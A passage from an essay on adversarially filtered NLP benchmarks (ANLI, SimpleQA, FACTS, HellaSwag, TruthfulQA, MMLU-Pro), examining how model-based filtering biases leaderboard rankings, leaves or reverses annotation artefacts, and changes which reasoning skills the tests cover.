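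"All data" means SNLI, MultiNLI, ANLI's own training examples and a fact-checking dataset converted to NLI. The MultiNLI column gives accuracy on development examples from familiar genres.

Trained on the same data, RoBERTa beats XLNet by 1.4 points on MultiNLI and by 6.2 on ANLI's first round. XLNet leads by 1.8 and 3.9 points on the two rounds whose examples were written to fool RoBERTa. BERT comes within a point of RoBERTa on those two rounds, though it trails RoBERTa by five points on MultiNLI and by 16 on the first round.

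The top two rows show BERT and RoBERTa trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI. Whichever model a round targeted scores lower on it than the other, so their ranking reverses when the target changes. On the later rounds, both score below the 33% expected from guessing.

Chance could explain some of this. With 1,000 or 1,200 examples in each test set, a gap of up to about four points between two models may be sampling error, so XLNet's lead over RoBERTa is only suggestive. BERT's lead of 6.7 points over RoBERTa in the third round is harder to attribute to chance. A change in subject matter probably did not cause the shift between the first two rounds, because Nie and colleagues selected the premises for both from Wikipedia in the same way.

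Bowman used these scores in his 2022 talk as an example of "ranking artifacts", his term for patterns in a ranking that someone could predict from how the test was made, without knowing anything about the models' ability.

Phang and colleagues' evidence on human-written sets is weaker than their evidence on filtering. They trained their models on SNLI and MultiNLI and tested them on ANLI. On the first round, about half did no better than chance, but the stronger models did much better. On the second and third rounds, most models scored near chance. The largest DeBERTa models scored higher, while RoBERTa-large, which the test's writers had targeted, scored well below chance.

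Phang and colleagues also tested AdversarialQA, a set of reading-comprehension questions from the *Beat the AI* project, which people wrote to fool three target models. Questions written against stronger targets were harder for all the models, and better models generally still did better. Only two of the targets in ANLI and AdversarialQA were among the 18 models, and neither was as strong as the targets that had most changed the rankings on filtered test sets, so they drew no firm conclusion about adversarial collection.

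Bowman's claim that such sets cannot measure relative performance is stronger than this evidence supports. Human-written sets clearly put the model they target at a disadvantage, but they can still reveal a big improvement, as they did with DeBERTa. Nobody has shown that they seriously misrank unrelated models.

### Scores taken on their own

A score on a fooling set is even harder to interpret without another model to compare it with. A model's error rate on the whole task has two parts:

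P(M wrong) = P(A wrong) × P(M wrong, given A wrong) + P(A right) × P(M wrong, given A right)

The fooling set gives only one of the four quantities on the right, the probability that M is wrong when A is wrong. In the example of 1,000 questions, C correctly answered 70 of the 100 that A got wrong. From those figures alone, C's accuracy on the whole task could be anywhere from 7% to 97%. Even that range can't be calculated without A's error rate.

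Bowman found researchers who treated such scores as plain measures of ability. Besides the paper that cited ANLI to show that models ignore negation, another cited it to show that they struggle to reason about numbers and word meanings. A third used results on AFLite-filtered data to argue that language models do not understand language at all. AFLite doesn't force any model's score to zero, because its simple classifiers are weaker than the model that supplies their embeddings. But Bowman points out that it can still distort a score by any amount, in ways unrelated to the skill the dataset is meant to test.

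He thought this kind of underclaiming was dangerous even when it was meant to discourage careless use of AI. A company that can see its system working has little reason to trust researchers who say it doesn't work, and may ignore their warnings about bias. He also argued that researchers who underestimate current systems will be late to prepare for the effects of better ones.

### Using more than one target

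Like Dynabench's founders, Phang and colleagues suggest using a varied group of models as the target. They also suggest weighting each example according to which target models it was hard for.

Variety among the target models matters. ANLI's later rounds used several targets, but all were copies of RoBERTa. When RoBERTa was trained on the same data as the targets, it scored only 19.3% on the second round and 20.4% on the third. Nie and colleagues took this as a sign that the writers had found weaknesses of the whole class of models. It also means that using several near-identical targets does little to reduce a test set's bias against their model family.

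The selection rule also affects how the models used to choose the examples score. If the test set keeps only examples that all of these models fail, they all score zero. A rule that requires only a majority to fail lowers their scores less. For example, one criterion for including a programming task in BigCodeBench-Hard was that fewer than half of a panel of models had solved it.

Li proved that voting on such a panel can never raise a member's score. Suppose a panel of eight models keeps a task if fewer than four of them solve it, and an outside model replaces one member, M. The replacement can affect only tasks that exactly three of the other seven members solved and on which M and the outsider differ. The test set includes the tasks in this group that M failed if M votes, and the ones M solved if the outsider votes instead. M therefore scores at least as high on the set chosen without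 its vote, provided that the answers scored are the same ones used in the vote.

To find out how much a vote costs, Li drew random panels from stored results for many models.

| Benchmark | Panel size | Points lost by a member through its own vote |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 8 | 4.07 |
| BigCodeBench | 96 | 0.39 |
| MMLU, with MMLU-Pro's rule | 8 | 6.48 |
| MMLU, with MMLU-Pro's rule | 64 | 1.03 |

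A loss of four to six points could easily change the order of models on a leaderboard. Large panels remove most of the loss, but few benchmark makers will want to run 96 models. Scoring the panel members on a different prompt format also helps. When panels of eight voted using one format of the BigCodeBench tasks and Li scored their members on another, the members lost 1.24 points, less than a third of their loss on the format used for voting.

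Models that did not vote but belonged to a voter's family also lost points, though fewer than the voters did. Li compared panels of eight models that included four from one family with panels that included only one, keeping the panels' average ability about equal. When four of its models were on the panel, the family's other models lost 0.66 points on average. For six of the seven families tested, the loss was too consistent to be chance. Enlarging the panel did not reliably prevent the loss, because bigger random panels also contained more models from the same family.

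These experiments show that panels should be large and varied if their members will appear on the leaderboard. They don't show that a varied panel ranks models correctly, because Li tested how much each family lost but didn't test whether the resulting order matched the models' ability at the task.

### Keeping the filter models off the leaderboard

Another remedy is to filter with models that nobody intends to rank. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, was instead filtered against leading models of the time, and OpenAI did something similar for SimpleQA.

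*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. Question writers saw four OpenAI models' answers to each question and could keep it only if at least one answer was wrong. For most of the project, all four models were versions of GPT-4. This filter is weak, since three of the four answers could be right, but it used models from only one company.

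Wei and colleagues checked whether they had made a test that was hard only for OpenAI's models by running it on models from Anthropic.

| Model | Correct (%) | Declined to answer (%) | Correct when it answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 1.0 | 38.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 35.0 | 44.5 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 42.7 | 9.2 | 47.0 |

Wei and colleagues concluded that the questions were probably hard for leading models in general. That is reasonable, because the questions weren't easy for Claude either, but it doesn't show that the comparison is fair. Writers discarded questions when all four OpenAI answers were right. This filter may have lowered GPT-4o's score by several points, even though GPT-4o still beat Claude on the share of all questions answered correctly. Claude led by 6.5 points on the share of attempted questions answered correctly, and the filter could be responsible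 for some of that lead. To find out, Wei and colleagues would have needed to score both models on the discarded questions.

Google avoided this problem in one part of its FACTS suite of factual tests but not in another. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard*) built FACTS Parametric from questions that reflect what users want to know and that a model must answer from memory. They tested five open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on these questions and kept only the ones that all five got wrong. They chose open-weight models to keep the selection separate from the closed models on the leaderboard.

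The resulting 2,104 questions separated the ranked models well, with scores from 15.7% for Grok 4 Fast to 76.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. No ranked model had voted, so none was penalized for its own vote. But open-weight models can be related to closed ones, since Google and OpenAI release both kinds. Cheng and colleagues describe the filtering as unbiased, a claim that needs evidence about related models as well as individual ones.

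Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro also helped select the questions. Using a search tool, it supplied the provisional answers used to mark the five filter models, and a question was kept only if a Wikipedia page in Gemini's search results supported its answer. Human annotators later checked and sometimes corrected the answers, but they couldn't restore questions that had already been removed. The selection may have favoured facts that Gemini models retrieve easily, which would help Gemini, though the effect could be small because the ranked models had to answer without searching. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the final answers. Cheng and colleagues found that a mixed panel of graders gave the same ranking, which is good evidence about the grading but doesn't test the choice of questions.

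For FACTS Search, which measures how well models use a search engine, Cheng and colleagues removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered correctly without searching. That model is also on the leaderboard, where it has the lowest accuracy of the 15 models, at 60.0%. It came ninth on FACTS Parametric. Its lower rank on FACTS Search is consistent with a penalty from the filter, but the model may simply be poor at searching. Gemini 3 Pro, from the same family, came first on both tests. Unlike SimpleQA's makers, Cheng and colleagues had a good reason for the filter, since a question that a model can answer from memory is a poor test of searching, but they could have filtered the questions with a model that wasn't on the leaderboard.

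Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built *JMedEthicBench*, which tests whether models refuse unethical medical requests in Japanese, and then checked it for bias. They kept a request if at least two of five filter models refused it. Refusing is the right response, so this is the reverse of adversarial selection, and any bias should favor the filter models and models related to them.

The 15 models from the same families as the filter models scored about 1.1 points higher on a ten-point safety scale than three models from other families. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.30), but with only three outside models, the test could have detected only a very large difference. Another method put the gap between 0.03 and 2.11 points. Liu and colleagues argue that the gap reflects real differences in safety, because the Claude and GPT models accounted for it while the Gemini and DeepSeek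 models scored below the three outside models. That is plausible, but these averages can't separate a family's safety from an advantage in the selection. Li's method can separate the two because it swaps one panel member and leaves everything else unchanged.

In a second check, Liu and colleagues compared models' scores on conversations written by a model from their own family with their scores on other conversations. Several models had written these conversations, which try to talk a model into complying. After adjusting for each model's average score and each conversation's difficulty, they found that Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on conversations written by a Claude model than on others. Gemini and Qwen models showed no clear difference. A model can therefore affect its family's scores by writing the test as well as by filtering it.

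Using outside models solves the simplest problem, ranking a model on a set built from its own failures. It doesn't solve the problem in the opening example, where B and C were both outsiders and C still won. To solve that, researchers need to know how the models do on the examples the filter removed. If benchmark makers kept a random sample of those examples, checked them as carefully as the rest and published how many they had removed, anyone could calculate both parts of a model's error rate. In the example, a sample from the 900 questions that A got right would show C failing about 13% of them and B about 7%, enough to put B back in front.

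## Whether annotation artefacts survive adversarial selection

Even a test set that ranked models fairly would measure ability poorly if models could score well by using annotation artefacts. Adversarial selection should reduce this problem because it removes the examples that the target model gets right, including many that it gets right by using an artefact. Bowman and Dahl concede that selection helps with trivial artefacts, and Dynabench's founders expected repeated rounds to remove every bias. But removing the examples where a cue works can leave only those where it suggests the wrong answer, and a model can learn that pattern too.

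### How a cue can change sides

Suppose 100 hypotheses in a pool of NLI pairs contain the word "never", and 70 of those pairs are contradictions. The target model has learned this pattern and labels all 100 pairs as contradictions. It gets 70 right and 30 wrong, so an adversarial filter keeps only the 30 it got wrong.

| Pairs containing "never" | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral | Best score from the word alone |
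|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pool | 70 | 15 | 15 | 70% |
| After adversarial selection | 0 | 15 | 15 | 50% |
| If "never" gave nothing away | 15 | 15 | 15 | 33% |

In the selected set, "never" rules out contradiction. A model that has learned this can guess between the other two labels and get half the pairs right without reading the premise. That is a lower score than the old cue gave, but the new cue has no exceptions, while the old one had 30. The new cue could also give a higher score than the old one. If 25 of the 30 remaining pairs were neutral, a model could score 83% by always answering "neutral".

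To make the word "never" uninformative, the filter would have had to keep 15 of the contradictions. But nothing makes a filter stop at that number if it removes every example a fixed target model gets right. AFLite is less prone to this problem because it retrains its classifiers after every pass. Once most of the contradictions are gone, the new classifiers no longer associate "never" with contradiction, so the remaining contradictions no longer count as easy.

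When a cue is reversed, a model trained on ordinary data will follow the old pattern and lose points, which is what supporters of adversarial tests want. But a model trained on examples selected in the same way as the test examples can learn the new pattern and gain points without being better at the task.

### ANLI without its premises

Nie and colleagues checked ANLI for artefacts by training RoBERTa on hypotheses alone. Guessing would score about 33% on each of these test sets.

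| RoBERTa's input and training data | ANLI round 1 | ANLI round 2 | ANLI round 3 | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis, all data | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 | 91.0 |
| Hypothesis only, all data | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 | 71.4 | 60.2 |
| Hypothesis only, ANLI data | 51.0 | 42.6 | 41.5 | 47.0 | 51.9 |
| Hypothesis only, SNLI and MultiNLI data | 33.1 | 29.4 | 32.2 | 71.8 | 62.0 |

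The bottom row supports adversarial collection. Cues from SNLI and MultiNLI don't raise scores above chance on ANLI's test sets, although they raise them almost 40 points above chance on SNLI. On ANLI's second round, the score is about four points below chance, slightly more than sampling error would explain. Some of the cues may go with different labels there than they did in SNLI and MultiNLI.

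However, when the training data includes ANLI, a model given only the hypotheses scores 9 to 16 points above chance. The writers had left new patterns that a model could not have learned from the older datasets. ANLI's selection therefore seems to have replaced some artefacts with new ones and weakened others.

Nie and colleagues describe the hypothesis-only scores as poor. The full model barely beats the hypothesis-only model on the second and third rounds, and they considered whether this was because the test is very hard or because the training data is bad. To rule out bad training data, they trained RoBERTa on ANLI alone. It scored about 86% on MultiNLI, matching BERT trained on nearly six times as many examples from SNLI and MultiNLI. They concluded that the test sets are so hard that the best models can't do better than a model that sees only the hypothesis.

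That experiment shows that the training data is useful, but it doesn't show that the test sets are free of artefacts. A test can be very hard for a model that reads the premise even if some of its answers can be guessed from the hypothesis alone. In a footnote, Nie and colleagues concede that "some bias remains in how people phrase hypotheses", such as more negation in contradictions, and say this explains why the baseline is "slightly above chance". "Slightly" understates the first-round result, where the baseline is sixteen points above chance.

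The remaining artefacts also matter more when the full model's score is low. On SNLI, RoBERTa achieves about 64% of its full gain over chance when it sees only the hypothesis. On ANLI, it achieves 40% in the first round but over 80% in the second and third, so most of its success above chance in those two rounds could in principle come from the hypothesis. But RoBERTa was the target model for both rounds, so selection had lowered its full score. A stronger model would outscore the hypothesis-only baseline by more.

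The hypothesis-only scores fell from 49.7% to 42.8%, which is modest evidence for the founders' prediction that repeated rounds gradually remove biases. Three rounds are too few to tell whether the score would have kept falling to 33%, and the third round also used new kinds of text.

Nie and colleagues looked for artefacts in the style of individual writers by using test examples from writers who contributed nothing to the training data. After training on all the training data, RoBERTa scored 49.7% on these examples and 53.7% on the whole test set, a difference the researchers call negligible. But the gap appeared only after training on ANLI. When trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI, RoBERTa scored 31.4% on these examples and 31.1% overall, and BERT scored 19.9% and 19.8%. Some of the improvement from training on ANLI therefore probably came from learning how particular people write. This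 check can't detect habits that all the writers share, because learning them would help a model equally on both sets.

In an outside test, *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) also concluded that ANLI has fewer artefacts than MultiNLI. They deleted whole classes of words from NLI data, on the theory that a model shouldn't be able to learn much from sentences that no longer make sense. When they removed every noun from BERT's MultiNLI training data, it lost only 3 points on the unaltered test set. When they removed the nouns from all of RoBERTa's training data, including ANLI, it lost 16 points on ANLI's first round, 9 on the second and 3 on the third. RoBERTa still scored 57.6% on the first round, which they took as a sign that ANLI contains patterns a model can use without the nouns. Some of that score may be legitimate, because the test sentences still had their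 nouns and RoBERTa knew what they meant from its pretraining.

### A statistical test for single-word cues

These baselines show that the hypotheses contain cues but don't identify them. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a way to find them word by word. They define a competency problem as a task in which the answer should depend on how the words combine, and no single feature, such as the presence of one word, should help predict it. If there are three labels, each should be correct for a third of the examples that contain "never", and the same goes for every other word. Any departure from this even split counts as an artefact.

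To decide whether a departure is too big to be chance, they calculate

z = (p̂ − p₀) ÷ √(p₀ × (1 − p₀) ÷ n)

where n is the number of times the word appears, p̂ is the share of those appearances with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected without an artefact. SNLI has about 28,000 different words, so a few would look suspicious by luck alone. Gardner and colleagues corrected for this, which puts the threshold at a z of roughly 5.

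In the original pool of the "never" example, n is 100, p̂ is 0.7 and p₀ is one third, which gives a z of 7.8, so the test flags the word. After selection, the most common label has 15 of the 30 pairs and z is only 1.9, so the word passes, even though it now rules out one label. The test would flag the same pattern in 300 pairs. A small adversarial test set can therefore appear free of cues because it has too few examples for the test to detect them.

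In SNLI, the test flagged far more words than earlier studies had. Those studies had looked for words that almost determine the label, such as "nobody". Gardner and colleagues also found common words that are weakly associated with a label, including "for" and "to" with neutral, and "there" and "near" with entailment.

They also worked out why data written by people tends to have such leanings. In their model, a writer thinks of an example at random. If it combines a certain word with a label that feels wrong for that word, the writer discards it with probability r and thinks of another. With two labels, the word then appears with the favoured label

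1 ÷ (2 − r)

of the time. If r is 0.2, the share is 55.6%, not 50%. Nobody would notice that in a hundred examples, but it would pass the threshold after about 2,000 appearances. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't dilute the leaning. It only makes the leaning easier to detect, and easier for a model to learn. Hiring more writers helps when their habits differ, but not when the habits come from shared instructions or from ordinary usage.

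People who edit existing examples have the same difficulty. If every edit changes the label, any word the editor leaves alone in a positive review now appears in a negative one, and vice versa, like "never" in the earlier example. Gardner and colleagues proved that the practical way to avoid this is to change the label in about half the edits, whichever words are involved. Their proof relies on strong assumptions that they admit real editing can't meet.

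Two of the contrast sets described earlier fit this prediction. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, about 43% of the edits for a typical word changed the label, and almost every word in the edited questions passed the test. In the IMDb film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many cues as the originals. Scoring each original together with its edits, as contrast consistency does, avoids much of the problem, because a model that relies only on a word found in both versions can't get both answers right.

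Gardner and colleagues report more encouraging evidence on filtering in *Competency Problems*. They tested a subset of SNLI examples that other researchers had selected because a model's confidence in the right answer fluctuated during training. The subset had far fewer flagged words than a random sample of the same size. This filter differs from keeping a target model's errors, since it would exclude an example that the model always gets wrong. But the result shows that a filter can reduce weak cues as well as strong ones.

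Editing by crowdworkers produced worse training data. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) used 1,700 SNLI pairs along with versions that workers had minimally edited to change the label, 8,300 pairs in all. RoBERTa did no better on MultiNLI when trained on these than when trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. It did worse on a test that adds "and false is not true" to hypotheses, which introduces a negative without changing their meaning. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened the link between negation and contradiction, perhaps the cue that editing was supposed to weaken. They still consider edited examples valuable for testing, especially when experts write them.

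### The limits of balancing

Balancing a dataset means making every word equally common with every label. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that this can't remove every misleading pattern, and that removing them all would be undesirable.

Their first example is a tiny training set for sentiment analysis. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears once with each label, so the set passes Gardner and colleagues' test. But a model can get every example right by memorising pairs of words. Such a model labels "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". To prevent this, dataset builders would have to balance pairs of words as well, and then longer phrases.

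Balancing a dataset completely leaves a model nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate this with a function of two digits that equals 1 when the digits differ and 0 when they match. Neither digit alone reveals the answer, but the two together determine it. If someone adds examples until each pair of digits appears equally often with both answers, the digits no longer predict the answer. The same happens with language once the balanced phrases are as long as the longest text. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some level of balancing would remove the spurious patterns and keep the useful ones.

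They also argue that models need some of these patterns. People rely on default assumptions when a text leaves something out, for example that an elephant is taller than a zebra or that someone who receives a gift is happy. These assumptions sometimes fail, so a strict definition would call them spurious, but they are what people mean by common sense. A filter that removed every question answerable from such defaults would leave a strange test of commonsense reasoning. Gardner and colleagues similarly accept that the word "amazing" is evidence that a reviewer liked a film, and that a company that only wants accurate sentiment classifications should let its model use it.

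These arguments are stronger against balancing training data than against balancing tests. Models don't need to learn the task from a test set, so its makers can include many exceptions to a common pattern without depriving a model of the pattern. They can't balance every combination of words in a test either, since the same text would then need two different answers, but they only need to break up the shortcuts that models are likely to use. Schwartz and Stanovsky agree that balancing removes some of these shortcuts.

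A filter is also limited by the model it uses. Stronger models pick up subtler patterns, so filtering with an older model can leave cues that a newer one will find. Schwartz and Stanovsky describe the result as an arms race, in which dataset makers filter harder and developers build larger models that still solve the new datasets.

### Multiple-choice tests without the question

On multiple-choice benchmarks, the usual partial-input baseline is a model that sees the answer options but not the question. Two recent audits cover several benchmarks whose makers used adversarial selection. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) removed the question and asked ordinary language models to choose anyway. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the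 right option from the options alone and tested it on items it had not seen. Training gives a model more opportunity to find any patterns in the options.

| Benchmark | Guessing (%) | Gemma 3 12B with the question | Gemma 3 12B without it | Qwen3-4B trained on options only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25 | 79.2 | 64.6 | 87 |
| GoldenSwag (cleaned HellaSwag) | 25 | – | – | 93 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 58.9 | 49.8 | – |
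| PIQA | 50 | 86.4 | 77.1 | – |
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 50 | – | – | 83 |
| MMLU | 25 | – | – | 39 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | – | – | 41 |

In HellaSwag, a model must choose the most sensible ending for a short passage. The right endings come from video captions and how-to articles. The original GPT model of 2018 generated the wrong ones, and the makers used adversarial filtering to keep those that a model scored as plausible. Human validators then reviewed the items. The filter worked against the models of its day, but the right endings were still written by people and the wrong ones by a weak language model.

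Later models can tell the right endings from the wrong ones. Chizhov and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash review all 10,042 validation items, and checked a sample of its judgments against people's. It found grammatical errors or typos in the wrong endings of 68.6% of items and in the right endings of 24.1%. In 85.1% of items, some of the wrong endings were implausible whatever the passage said. For example, one recommends improving a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats".

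On average, about 68% of the models' answers stayed the same when the passage was removed. All ten models gave the right answer without it on 18% of the items. Memorisation of test items can't easily explain the unchanged answers, because many of them were wrong.

Chizhov and colleagues also released GoldenSwag, a corrected subset of HellaSwag on which untrained models do worse without the passage. Yet Chandak and colleagues' trained model scored 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on the full benchmark. The cleaning had removed the items that models could already answer without the passage, but it left, or even concentrated, other differences between right and wrong endings that a model could learn.

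MMLU-Pro shows a similar increase for a different reason. The trained model's lead over guessing rose from 14 points on MMLU to 31 on MMLU-Pro, whose developers filtered MMLU's questions with a panel of models and also used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong options. Selecting hard questions does not remove cues introduced while writing the options. In one chemistry question, nine of the ten options are amounts in joules per kelvin, while the right answer is a bare "0".

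WinoGrande passes the test, since Gemma falls to chance without the question. But Gemma scored only 9 points above chance with the question, so its score could not fall far. The result is also weak evidence that AFLite, the program that filtered WinoGrande, removed artefacts. The options are single words that name the two candidates, such as "trophy" and "suitcase", so they have almost no room for artefacts. The patterns that AFLite was supposed to remove are in the sentence that serves as the question, like the link between "exciting" and the toy that the monkey loved. Removing the whole sentence removes those patterns too. A useful partial-input baseline for WinoGrande would have to keep some of the sentence and hide the part that settles the answer.

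### Negation in TruthfulQA

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans measure whether models repeat common misconceptions, using 817 questions that some people would answer falsely. For a little over half of the questions, they tested candidates on GPT-3 as they wrote them and dropped those it reliably got right.

The original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA had several wrong answers to each question, often paraphrases of one another, so a model could do well by choosing the odd one out. In 2025 the benchmark's makers replaced it with a version that has one right and one wrong answer per question, announced in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. Where they could, they chose wrong answers similar in format and length to the right ones.

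The new version has a different cue. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) built a simple classifier that uses six surface features of each answer, including its length, hedging words and number of negatives. It identifies true answers with 68.9% accuracy without using the question or any knowledge of the world. Negation contributes most of this accuracy. According to the project's web page, 25% of the true answers open with a negative, compared with 6% of the false ones.

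This cue follows from the subject, because the true answer to a question that invites a common misconception is often "No". The adversarial questions, which the makers had tested against GPT-3, were no freer of this cue than the rest. When Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that contributed most to the pattern, 56.2% of the adversarial pairs remained, compared with 64.9% of the others.

They removed the pairs with a program called Audit-Prune, which avoids the mistake in the "never" example. After every removal, it measures how well the six features still predict the answer, and it stops once they are close to useless. It then restores any pair it can without exceeding the leakage limit. This left 476 of the 790 pairs. Namjoo and colleagues measure leakage with AUC, the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 means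 the features are useless.

| 476 pairs chosen by | AUC from the six surface features |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.715 |
| AFLite | 0.603 |
| Audit-Prune | 0.528 |

AFLite removed more than half of the leakage without being given specific cues to target. Audit-Prune did better, but the comparison favours it because Namjoo and colleagues scored both programs on the features that Audit-Prune was built to neutralise. Chandak and colleagues' trained model scored 83% from the answers alone, well above the 68.9% from the six features, so there are probably other cues that Audit-Prune doesn't measure.

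Leakage measured with the same six features was lower in ANLI than in SNLI or MultiNLI. This result and those of Talman and colleagues suggest that adversarial collection reduced the most obvious cues in NLI, although hypothesis-only models still beat chance.

### Whether models use the cues

A partial-input baseline proves that a cue exists, but not that a model given the whole example relies on it. Someone who understands a passage will usually choose the right ending whether or not the wrong ones contain typos. Chandak and colleagues say of their own results that a model need not exploit such shortcuts when it can see the question.

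TruthfulQA's makers used a similar argument to defend their old scores. They ran the same models on the old and new versions and found a very high correlation between the scores. Nearly every model did better on the new version, even though it removed the odd-one-out shortcut. They concluded that models had not exploited the shortcut much. That is reasonable for this shortcut but less reassuring about shortcuts in general, because the new version contains the negation cue and a model can get 50% by guessing.

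A model can also answer correctly without seeing the question because it knows which of two statements is true, rather than because it has found an artefact. PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, may be an example. Gemma answers 77.1% of them correctly from the options alone, yet Namjoo and colleagues' six features are almost useless on PIQA. Gemma may be recognising that one option would never work in practice, or using a subtler pattern that the six features miss.

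*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, distinguishes between these cases. It has three strong models answer from the options alone and examines how they succeed. Models score much higher on items they can also answer this way. But they score slightly lower on items where the toolkit detects an actual shortcut than on the rest. Counting every options-only success as a shortcut would therefore exaggerate how much shortcuts inflate scores.

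Researchers can test whether a model uses a cue by changing the cue while keeping the right answer the same. Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write 131 new pairs in which the false answer has the negatives, hedging and extra length usual in true ones. A second model and then a person checked which answers were true. The researchers then trained simple classifiers on TruthfulQA's answers, using the internal representations of nine existing models. The classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B scored 26.7% on the reversed pairs, where guessing would score 50%, so it had clearly learned the cue. After training on the cleaned pairs, it scored 45.0% on the reversed pairs. Five of the nine classifiers improved by more than chance would explain, and none changed significantly on a set of naturally written pairs. This is good evidence about classifiers trained on TruthfulQA, but it doesn't show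 that a chatbot answering the questions uses the same cue.

The evidence on whether models rely on annotation artefacts in ANLI is mixed. Talman and colleagues shuffled the words in its test sets, which leaves every single-word cue in place. RoBERTa trained on all the data fell to between 34% and 36%, close to chance and well below the hypothesis-only scores on the same rounds. A model that relied mainly on individual words should have kept more of its score. The test isn't conclusive, because a model may also fail on scrambled text if it has never seen any.

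Adding ANLI to the training data also did little to reduce RoBERTa's reliance on older cues. Its accuracy on the SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong rose only from 84.5% to 84.7%. On the test that appends "and false is not true", it rose from 61.9% to 62.2%, far below its 91% on ordinary MultiNLI pairs, though the odd phrase may account for some of that gap. But the same training raised its score on a test of numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%. The new examples seem to have taught RoBERTa new skills without changing how it responded to the older cues.

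A low partial-input score doesn't prove that a test is free of artefacts either. HANS depends on words that the premise and hypothesis share, and a model that sees only the hypothesis can't detect that overlap. Namjoo and colleagues give the same warning about their own audit, which looks only at the answers.

Even when some models use a cue, it may affect all models about equally. Namjoo and colleagues ranked 14 models on the full TruthfulQA and on the cleaned version. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.915, where 1 means the same order. Rankings on random subsets of the same size had an average correlation of 0.961 with the full ranking, and 8% of these subsets had a lower correlation than the cleaned version. On this benchmark, removing a cue that could identify more than two thirds of the true answers changed the order of the models only slightly more than removing pairs at random.

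## Whether the selected examples still represent the task

A test set with no artefacts can still misrepresent a task if it covers only part of that task. Bowman and Dahl expected adversarial selection to cause this problem by removing examples that test skills the target model already has. Several other groups have collected data that can be used to test this prediction.

### The skills that ANLI tests

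*ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) classifies all 3,200 examples in ANLI's development sets by the reasoning they require. One linguist with ten years' experience spent several hundred hours tagging them, using 40 tags grouped under broad headings. The linguist applied a tag only if that kind of reasoning helped determine the label, so a pair with a date in its premise was tagged as numerical only if a reader needed the date to answer. A pair could have several tags.

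| Reasoning required (% of pairs) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical (quantities, dates, ages, counting) | 40.8 | 38.5 | 20.3 |
| Basic (word meanings, negation, comparison, cause and effect) | 31.4 | 41.2 | 50.2 |
| Reference (who or what a phrase refers to, names, family ties) | 24.5 | 29.4 | 27.5 |
| Tricky (word order, implied meaning, wordplay) | 29.5 | 29.1 | 25.6 |
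| Outside knowledge and plausibility | 58.4 | 62.7 | 63.9 |

Over the three rounds, numerical reasoning fell by half while basic inference rose by nearly 19 points. The target models and the source texts both changed over the same rounds, so either could have caused the shift.

The first two rounds can be compared fairly cleanly because Nie and colleagues used the same source of Wikipedia premises for both. The second target, RoBERTa, had also trained on the first round's examples. The share of numerical pairs fell by 2.3 points, which could easily be chance with 1,000 pairs in each round, though Williams and colleagues suggest it fell because the new target had improved at them. The ten-point rise in basic inference is too large to be chance, and the source texts can't explain it. The new target probably led writers to try different kinds of examples, although some of the writers may have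 changed too.

The third round added new source texts. Across the whole dataset, 39.7% of the pairs with Wikipedia premises require numerical reasoning, compared with 17.2% for news, 10.5% for how-to articles and 3.5% for fiction. About 200 of the third round's 1,200 development pairs have Wikipedia premises. The published percentages imply that roughly 40% of those 200 require numerical reasoning, almost the same share as in the first round. The fall to 20.3% therefore came almost entirely from the new texts, and there is little sign that retraining had fixed the models' weakness with numbers. By the same calculation, about 42% of the third round's Wikipedia pairs require basic inference, close to the second round's level, so the new texts also account for most of the later rise in basic inference. A sample of 200 has a margin of error of about seven points either way, which is small compared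 with the 20-point difference in numerical reasoning.

The change of model explains about half of the rise in basic inference but very little of the fall in numerical reasoning. Every category covers at least a fifth of the pairs in every round, so ANLI did not narrow to a single weakness. However, the categories are broad, and a narrower skill could disappear within one of them.

The classification is also partly a matter of judgment. A second linguist tagged 200 pairs and agreed with 92% of the decisions about broad headings, but agreement corrected for chance was only 0.34, where 1 is perfect. Nie and colleagues' earlier classification of a smaller sample put numerical reasoning at 10% in the third round, half the later figure. A bigger limitation is that the development sets contain only pairs that fooled the target. Nobody tagged the hypotheses that the models got right, so the table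 can't show what selection removed.

### The same passages with and without a target model

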